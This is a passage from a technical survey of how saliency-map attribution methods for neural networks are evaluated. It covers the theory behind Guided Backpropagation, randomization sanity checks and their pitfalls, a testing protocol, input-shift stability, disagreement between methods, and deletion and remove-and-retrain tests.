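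Guided Backpropagation doesn't quite fit the theorem about non-negative matrices, because it leaves the weights unchanged and removes only the negative parts of the signal as it passes backward through the network. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyzed the method in a random network and found that it approximately reproduces the input image.

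Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Cut the image into overlapping patches $y^{(j)}$, each the size of a filter. Up to a scale factor, the part of the map that comes from patch $j$ for class $k$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij,k})\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf 1\big[w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)} > 0\big],$$

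where $w^{(i)}$ is a filter and $V_{ij,k}$ is the output weight that connects this filter at this patch to the class. For the plain gradient $h(V)$ is simply $V$. For Guided Backpropagation it is $\max(V, 0)$, because the method discards negative signals. The map adds up these parts, each in its patch's own place.

With many filters the sum is close to $N$ times its average, and since $V$ and $w$ are independent, the average is a product of two averages. The indicator keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch. Among those, the components at right angles to the patch cancel out and the component along it does not, so the average filter points in the direction of the patch:

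$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The other factor determines whether the map shows the image or noise. For the plain gradient, it is the average of $V$, which is 0, so the copies of the patch cancel and only random fluctuations are left. For Guided Backpropagation, it is the average of $\max(V,0)$, which is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This is positive, so the copies add up to the original patch, scaled to a standard length, and together the patches rebuild the image. The result does not depend on the class $k$.

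This also explains the behavior of the small network with sum-pooling, which gives every unit an output weight of +1. Even the plain gradient is then a sum of positive multiples of the active filters, so it can pick up the structure of the image. In a random network with output weights of both signs, the plain gradient would be noise.

Small filters make the image easy to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that, with filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, at most on the order of 1,000 filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. Without local connections, the image is hardly recovered. On images of 64 × 64 pixels, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reproduction than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, turns the output of the deconvolutional network, the forerunner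 of Guided Backpropagation, from noise into a recognisable image.

Trained networks are harder to analyse because their weights are not independent random numbers. The first layer of a trained classifier mostly detects edges, so patches without edges leave its units inactive and vanish from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues found that, in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16, the weights into two randomly chosen units had very similar distributions. They infer that, approximately, every unit in the layer passes nearly the same picture back to the input, so any positive mixture of these pictures looks like any other. The map is therefore a copy of the image with some patches removed by the trained filters, and it is nearly the same for every class. Two similar histograms are weak evidence for a claim about all the units in a layer, but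 the experiments also support it.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, drew two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same despite the new label.

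They also identified which layers affect the Guided Backpropagation map. When the convolutional layers had trained weights, the map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a middle one left it clean but brought back much of the background. This agrees with the correction to the randomization test in showing that the lower layers affect the map and the layers that choose between classes do not.

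### What alignment adds

A 2025 theory explains Guided Backpropagation, LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and the related method RectGrad by a single mechanism, with weaker assumptions than the earlier proofs. It classes all four as rules that filter out negative signals and attributes their behaviour to alignment, in which a signal that passes only through the weights of active units turns further towards the input at each layer.

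For Guided Backpropagation, a few lines of algebra show the core of this in a network without biases. Let $a$ be the list of activations that enter a layer, none of them negative. A unit $j$ in the layer is active only if $w_j \cdot a > 0$. The signals $R_j$ that arrive from above are not negative either, because the rule has removed those that were. The layer passes down $s = \sum_j R_j w_j$, summed over the active units, and therefore

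$$s \cdot a = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} R_j\,(w_j \cdot a) \;>\; 0$$

unless every signal is 0. The vector $s$ leans towards $a$. Next the rule removes the negative entries of $s$. Since $a$ has no negative entries, this can only increase $s \cdot a$, and it also makes $s$ shorter, so the angle between the two gets smaller or stays as it was. The layer below then receives non-negative signals in its turn, and the argument repeats down to the pixels, where $a$ is the image itself.

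This argument does not require random weights, many filters or non-negative matrices, but its conclusion is weaker. A positive dot product guarantees only that the angle between the map and the image is below 90 degrees, and how close they are depends on the weights. The plain gradient has no such guarantee, because its signals $R_j$ can be negative and the terms of the sum can cancel.

The 2025 account is also more favorable to the maps. It treats them as showing the input information that the model uses for its decision, whereas Nie and colleagues regard the same methods as only partially recovering the image. They disagree less than this suggests, since both accept that the map is built from the weights of active units, and in a trained network those units show which patches get through the filters. A developer could learn from such a map that the convolutional layers have dropped the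 background. But the network may use the surviving patches for every class, and in the experiments with VGG-16 the maps barely differed between classes. Someone who asks why the answer was "cat" and not "dog" needs the part of the signal that differs between the two, including the evidence against each, and these rules remove much of it.

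## Running the randomization test so that its result can be trusted

A randomization test produces a number, such as a rank correlation of 0.9 between the maps from a trained and a randomized network. That number depends on the attribution method, but also on how the tester processed the maps, which images they chose, which layers they randomized and how they measured similarity. Critics have shown that each of these choices can change whether the method passes.

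### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

The dispute began with a workshop version of the test, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They looked only at a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, and traced the method's apparent failure to two choices in the analysis.

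One choice was to take absolute values. The other was to include the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always scores 0 when the baseline is black. Once the signs are gone, these zeros are the lowest scores in both maps, so both rankings put the background last and the digit first. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pixels is 0 in both maps, tied pixels share their average rank, and the other scores are unrelated. For a large image the rank correlation is then about

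$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

The maps share the gap in rank between background and digit, which contributes the term $3q$, but not the order of pixels within the digit, which contributes $(1-q)^2$. The correlation is 0.86 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $q = 0.8$, although the maps agree only on where the digit is.

Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation on only the non-zero pixels, averaging over 50 images. It dropped as soon as they randomized the output layer, then levelled off near 0.4. Multiplying images by pairs of random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the input multiplier accounts for all of the remaining agreement. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0.

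Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. In these maps, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the layers were randomized. The sum of the scores, which completeness relates to the output, also shrank towards 0 in the randomized network. Ordinary drawing software hides this change because it stretches every map to the same range. The two researchers added that these results don't prove that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

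A tester should therefore keep the signs wherever they carry meaning, leave out pixels equal to the baseline, and work out what the multiplier would produce by itself.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the multiplier's effect by removing it. On the image classifier Inception, after randomization, Integrated Gradients without the multiplier had about half the SSIM of the usual version, and its maps looked random from the third randomized layer on. On BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, the scores from both versions changed immediately, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to 0.

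The difference arises because a word's score is a sum. A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector with many entries, and the tester adds up the scores of those entries. In a random network these scores have random signs and largely cancel. The typical size of the remaining sum depends on the vector's magnitude, so if the tokens' vectors have similar magnitudes, no token stands out. Pixel scores in a photograph aren't summed this way, so bright pixels stay visible. A test result for Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore doesn't carry over to text.

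In the same experiments, random weights made the network's function less smooth, so the sum that approximates the integral became less accurate. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using more steps or replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function. A tester who keeps the original number of steps may be comparing a proper map with numerical error, and checking completeness on the randomized network would reveal this.

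### Images that contain only one object

Sometimes a high similarity is the right result. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random one responds to its strokes because there is nothing else to respond to. Correct maps for the two networks could look much the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the model learns and which images the tester uses. They propose to average the change in the map over several tasks for which the same image could serve,

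$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random model.

They then built tasks in which a correct map must differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. The Guided Backpropagation map for a whole digit now differed clearly from the random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Each network reached 99% accuracy, and the maps marked the digit for the first and the added shape for the second.

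The hardest task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld further trained an existing ResNet-18 classifier on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the resulting network, but it marked both photographs for a random network and for the ResNet-18 before the extra training.

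The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores. It is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on training, but it doesn't show that the maps depend on the class. Each network had to use one kind of object and ignore another, and its convolutional layers could learn to drop the second kind. That fits the earlier finding that these maps reflect the lower layers. A stricter test would be to train one network to use the espresso for one class and the baboon for another, and then compare the maps for the two classes.

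Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass on a suitable task, the test is too weak a basis for choosing between them.

### Why noise scores so well

Imagine a method that ignores the model and returns random numbers. Its maps before and after randomization would be unrelated, and the test would rate it as highly sensitive to the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. For maps with fixed average brightness and no negative covariance, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is 0. One factor in the SSIM formula then shrinks to

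$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + C_2},$$

and the other factor is at most 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009, two maps of uniform noise get about 0.005 or less. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since unrelated noise averages 0.

Real maps mix a pattern with noise. Suppose the pattern has variance $s$ and each map has independent noise with variance $n$. Even if randomization leaves the pattern unchanged, the correlation between the maps before and after is only $s/(s+n)$. With three times as much noise variance as pattern variance, the correlation is 0.25, which a tester could easily record as a pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so this effect helps gradient maps pass, but not the cleaner maps of Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

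Binder and colleagues had started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly under randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the class's probability fell. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, which is relevant to the comparison but doesn't affect the proof.

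*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports similar figures for VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation scored better than Integrated Gradients on all six of the paper's quality measures, although Zimmermann and Loho had picked a favourable layer only for Guided Backpropagation. A random map also scored better than Integrated Gradients on one of the six, so these measures need controls as much as the randomization test does.

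### What survives when the top layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the randomized upper part. If $\varphi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake in an image, the output can't depend on that patch for any $g$, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score both before and after $g$ is randomized. When they kept a VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized the rest, LRP maps still highlighted hats, faces and the outline of a fish, and still left out the water and the grass.

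Strong activations also tend to stay important. Take two groups of activations that feed one unit through random weights with mean 0, and let every activation in the first group be at least $K$ times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\gamma}{K}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{size of second group}}{\text{size of first group}}}.$$

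That is about 3% for groups of equal size and $K = 10$. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever random weights the layers above it have.

Skip connections preserve even more. They carry activations around a layer and add them back afterwards, so randomizing the layer changes only one of the two terms in the sum. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values. A map that hardly changed in that situation would not show that the attribution method ignores the model, since the model itself had hardly changed. Recording the logits along with the maps guards against this misreading.

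The proposed remedy is to randomize the layers from the bottom up, or all at once. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared top-down and bottom-up randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in both orders. The maps' similarity to the originals fell faster with bottom-up randomization, and Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, now seemed sensitive to the weights.

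But the bottom-up order can hide a fault. Once the first layer is random, the activations above it change too, so a map will change even if the method doesn't depend on the weights of the last ten layers. The $z^+$ rule can look sensitive in this order, yet *When Explanations Lie* found that it can produce nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a trained network. The argument about surviving activations implies that a faithful map will keep some of its structure when the top layers are random, but it doesn't justify identical maps for two classes. Top-down randomization is still the right order for anyone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another.

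Binder and colleagues keep the test's basic idea but recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect at all, not to rank methods that pass.

### Two repairs and their limits

Hedström and colleagues offer two modified tests. The first deals with noise by averaging. It makes $N$ noisy copies $x_i$ of the image, computes a map $e$ for each copy from the trained network $f$ and from the randomized network $\hat f$, and compares the two averages:

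$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{sim}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(x_i; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(x_i; \hat f)\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

Averaging strongly raised the similarity scores of gradient-based maps but barely changed those of Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, as expected from the argument about noise. But it had little effect on the comparison between methods. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also takes 50 times as much computation and evaluates a smoother map than the one the user will see.

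The second modified test drops pairwise similarity. It sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins of equal width, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise after full randomization:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b, \qquad q_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$, and $\hat e$ is the map from the randomized network. Hedström and colleagues use 100 bins. With four bins, a map that has 85% of its pixels in one bin and 5% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.59. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the test score is 1.36. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so its map should be more disordered. The test needs only two maps per image. A method that always returns uniform noise gets a score of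 about 0, whereas it would get a near-perfect result with SSIM.

Entropy ignores where the scores are, though. Shuffling a map's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged, so a map whose highlighted region moved from the bird to the sky could score 0 despite having changed completely. A map that kept the bird's outline could score well if its values spread over more bins. This measure therefore needs to be used alongside one that takes position into account.

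Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten attribution methods and a random map on ImageNet with two networks, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method ranked best on all four tasks. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their order in the 2018 results. The random map usually ranked low, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly lower. All ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them passed if the test is treated as pass or fail.

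They also scored, from 0 to 1, how consistently each test behaves under both minor and disruptive changes to the images and the model. In all 16 combinations of task and methods, at least one of the repaired tests scored above the original, once by only 0.001, but no test scored above 0.74.

### How the measure decides the verdict

Papers from 2026 show that the test's result still depends heavily on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a small classifier for medical images that divides an image into 196 patches and computes the evidence for a class in each patch, so its map is part of the model rather than one added later. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps before and after for 28 images. The comparison included RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, and two rollout methods, which trace how a transformer mixes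 information between patches.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

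By cosine similarity, the model's own map fails badly. By the overlap of the highest-scoring patches it passes, since chance would give about 0.10. Angelakis rightly warns against relying on cosine for smooth maps without negative scores, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If two unrelated maps both have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

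When the scores vary by 20% around their mean, this is already 0.96. The number mostly records that both maps are nearly flat.

Angelakis also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures, the fourth being a divergence between the maps. The table contradicts this, because only attention rollout has a higher overlap, and a higher overlap means less sensitivity. The lowest rank correlation is also not necessarily the best, because a map whose order exactly reversed would score −1 and still be entirely predictable from the old one.

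How much of the network is randomized matters as much as the choice of measure. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) randomized a leaf-disease classifier in stages, starting from the last layer. SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.75 when only the last layer was random, 0.81 when the next block was random as well, and 0.26 when the whole network was random. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.39 at the first stage and 0.18 at the last. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, but they could have recorded a pass if they had tested only full randomization.

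Their conclusion seems sound for the question of why the model named one disease and not another. Noise is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's lower scores, because its maps are smooth. The final correlations of 0.18 and 0.26 are harder to interpret, because they may reflect only the shape of the leaf. The test used 40 images from four apple classes, each showing a single leaf on a plain background, and it included no comparison between two random networks.

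*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward computations instead of the maps. It describes an attribution method as a probability distribution $\Pi$ over paths from the output back towards the input, and measures the Hellinger distance between networks $A$ and $B$:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}.$$

The sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the networks have no path in common. Once the first layer was randomized, the distance was already close to its level for fully random models. Yet on a vision transformer, the magnitudes in the maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer was randomized.

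This shows designers of attribution methods where the loss occurs, because the paths change but adding them up into pixels hides the change. It doesn't help a person who has only the map. The distance also rises whenever the weights along the paths change, so any method that uses the weights can pass this test easily. *Playing the Network Backward* itself states that the failure remains at the level of the map.

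### A protocol

The following procedure takes the objections into account.

1. Decide what the map is supposed to show. If the claim is only that it depends on training, randomize the whole network. If the claim is that it explains the choice of one class over another, also randomize the last layer alone, and compare the trained network's maps for two classes.
2. Use images with at least two objects, only one of which determines the label. If the real images show a single object, build composites and train a copy of the model on them. Include several classes and a few dozen images or more.
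3. Replace weights, biases and normalization variables, and repeat with several random draws. Confirm that accuracy has fallen to chance. When randomizing layer by layer, go from the top down and record the logits at each step. Bottom-up randomization can be added, but not substituted.
4. Compute both maps with the same settings. For Integrated Gradients, check completeness on the randomized network and add steps if the sum is off.
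5. Keep signs where they carry meaning and exclude pixels that equal the baseline. Put the maps on a common scale by dividing each by the square root of its mean squared score, since the minimum and maximum depend on a few extreme pixels. If the method multiplies by the input, repeat the test without the multiplier.
6. Report rank correlation and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels, together with SSIM or the entropy measure. Don't rely on cosine similarity for maps without negative scores.
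7. Run controls through the same code. An edge detector has to fail. A noise map shows how good a score a method can get without using the model. Two different random networks show how much similarity the image and the architecture produce by themselves. Finally, compare the trained network's map with its map for a very slightly noisy copy of the image, which shows how much similarity is possible at all. If that value is only 0.3, a value of 0.2 after randomization means little.

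| Result | What it permits one to say |
|---|---|
| The map hardly changes even when the whole network is random | On this architecture and this kind of image, the method can't show what the model learned. With single-object images, repeat the test on composites first. |
| The map changes when the lower layers are random but not when only the top ones are | The map depends on learned filters and may show what they let through. It gives no reason for one class over another. |
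| The map changes when the last layer alone is random, and with all layers random it is no more similar than the maps of two random networks | The map depends on the weights that choose between classes. Whether the marked pixels matter to the output is still open. |
| The trained network's own maps disagree after a tiny change to the image | No verdict. Average over noisy copies and run the test again. |

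A failed test counts only against the method as it was run, with that rule, baseline and network, so a published result for VGG-16 can't replace testing the model in use. If two methods both pass, the one with the lower similarity score isn't necessarily the better explanation, because it may just be noisier.

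## Checking that the map is stable and marks pixels that matter

A map that depends on the trained weights can still mislead by changing when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed, or by marking pixels that the prediction doesn't depend on. Stability is the easier of the two to check.

### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested maps on pairs of networks that compute the same thing from differently encoded pictures. They add a fixed list of numbers $m$ to every input and correct the biases of the first layer to match. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$ gets the new bias

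$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w\cdot(x+m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + b_1 .$$

Every unit in the first layer then receives the same sum as before. All later activations, the output and the gradient also stay the same, so any change in the map must come from the encoding.

A one-layer model with two input pixels shows how gradient times input can change when only the pixel encoding changes. Suppose white is encoded as 1 and black as 0, and the model has weights (2, 3) and no bias. For an image with a white pixel followed by a black one, the input is (1, 0), the output is 2, and gradient times input is (2, 0). If white is instead encoded as 0 and black as −1, every input value drops by 1, and a bias of 5 offsets the shift. The same image is now (0, −1), the output is still 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, and the gradient is still (2, 3). But gradient times input is now (0, −3), so the white pixel's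 attribution has fallen from 2 to 0.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the baseline. A baseline of zeros gives the same attributions as gradient times input on this model, so it fails. A black baseline is (0, 0) in the first encoding and (−1, −1) in the second. The difference between the image and the baseline is (1, 0) in both, so the attributions stay at (2, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. Maps from the gradient and Guided Backpropagation stayed identical, while maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same under a uniform shift but changed when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image. The researchers then designed a shift that made several methods display a hand-drawn cat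 as the explanation for a digit.

The patterned tests added the pattern $m$ to every image except the baseline, which stayed uniform. If the tester adds $m$ to the baseline too, the difference $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path don't change, so Integrated Gradients returns exactly the same map as it did without the pattern. The cat is therefore evidence of a badly specified baseline more than of a defect in the method. This mistake is easy to make because image software often subtracts the average colour before the picture reaches the network, so a baseline of zeros means average colour instead of black.

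Passing is also weak evidence, because the two networks share their weights and activations, and a method that uses only those passes automatically. Guided Backpropagation passes this way, even though its maps barely change with the class.

Harder tests of stability change the picture itself. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented, by Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues among others, that someone can alter a map almost at will while hardly changing the prediction. It is harder here than in the shift test to tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so a tester who relies on them can mistake a weakness of the network for a weakness of the attribution method. If two nearly identical photographs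 get different outputs, their maps ought to differ too, so a tester should at least record the logits for both.

### How far methods disagree

Another warning sign is disagreement between two methods run on the same prediction, which can be checked without changing the input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost none compared the raw scores.

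Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the overlap between the top $k$ features of explanations $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The study compared six methods on tabular data, news text and photographs.

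On photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

The tabular data came from COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it was measured on the top five of the seven features. Two random sets of five share at least three features and 3.6 on average, so chance alone gives an agreement of 0.71. The overlap scores mean little until this baseline is subtracted.

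Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second estimates how much each feature contributes to it. For example, a loan applicant's income can contribute a lot to a score that would hardly change if the income rose slightly. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are correct either, since LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way and could make the same mistake.

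Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A better way would be to check the maps against the model's behavior.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The obvious check is to remove the pixels that a map marks as important and see whether the prediction gets worse. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a filler, such as the dataset's average colour, and records the probability of the class. The tester repeats this with the next-highest-scoring pixels until only filler is left. If the map is good, the probability falls early, so the area under the curve of probability against pixels removed is small. An insertion test starts from the filler and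 restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

Both tests take little compute and use the model that the map is supposed to explain. But a half-erased photograph is unlike the training images, so the probability may fall for that reason rather than because the marked pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

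The same thing happens with text. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest in one snippet lowered the network's score by 72%. Integrated Gradients chose a rather different set of words, and deleting those lowered the score just as much. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. One snippet doesn't show how common this is, but it shows that a large drop can't be interpreted without comparing it to the drop from random deletion.

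### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the flaw is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

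They applied this test to 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets: ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs. For this test and a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than randomly chosen pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps, also did no better than random, and for the gradient and Integrated Gradients it did worse than a single map. Two related methods did far better than random: squaring each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps. Squaring without averaging did only slightly better than random.

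It would be a mistake to conclude that Integrated Gradients marks pixels at random. Retraining measures how much information about the label is left in the altered images for a new network to learn. That is different from what the original network used, and a small example separates the two. Let the label depend on a signal $s$, and let $n$ be noise. The model receives three features:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_3 = n .$$

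A model that computes $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$ recovers $s$ perfectly. Setting $x_2$ to 0 changes its output to $s + \tfrac12 n$ and causes errors, so this model does use $x_2$. But a retrained model can compute $x_1 - x_3$, which also equals $s$, so its accuracy doesn't drop. Under ROAR, a map that marks $x_2$ as important would therefore count as wrong.

Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on an artificial dataset with this structure. Only four of its 16 features carry signal, and all 16 share a common noise. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the researchers removed the 12 signal-free features first. They took this as proof that the deletion test rewards the worst possible ranking. But a least-squares model will generally give those 12 features some weight to cancel the noise, so part of the fall reflects the model's actual reliance on them.

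The shape of the removed area matters as well. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered holes but not one large hole. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of birds without using any model, either as scattered dots or as a single rectangle in a random place. Accuracy after retraining was:

| Share of pixels removed | Random dots | Random rectangle |
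|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle is unrelated to the model, yet by ROAR's standard it is an excellent explanation. Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before running the test. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to remove such side effects. They argue that blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. This is true but not quite decisive, since blurring can also average out noise and so make better use of the information already there. Noise reduction can't explain the random rectangle's score, because the rectangle contains no information about the model.

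This also casts doubt on the methods that scored well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the methods that scored poorly removed pixels spread across the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. After retraining, accuracy didn't fall for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs, was among the best methods, and the paper's own method matched it once its maps were smoothed.

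A retraining result therefore needs a comparison with random masks of the same size and shape. Even then, it evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular map is right.

### Whether removal scores rank methods consistently

Someone holding a single map would like to know whether a method that does well on average also does well on the image at hand. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with one network, four attribution methods and an edge detector. Their main measure averages the fall in the class probability $f$ over $L$ removal steps,

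$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

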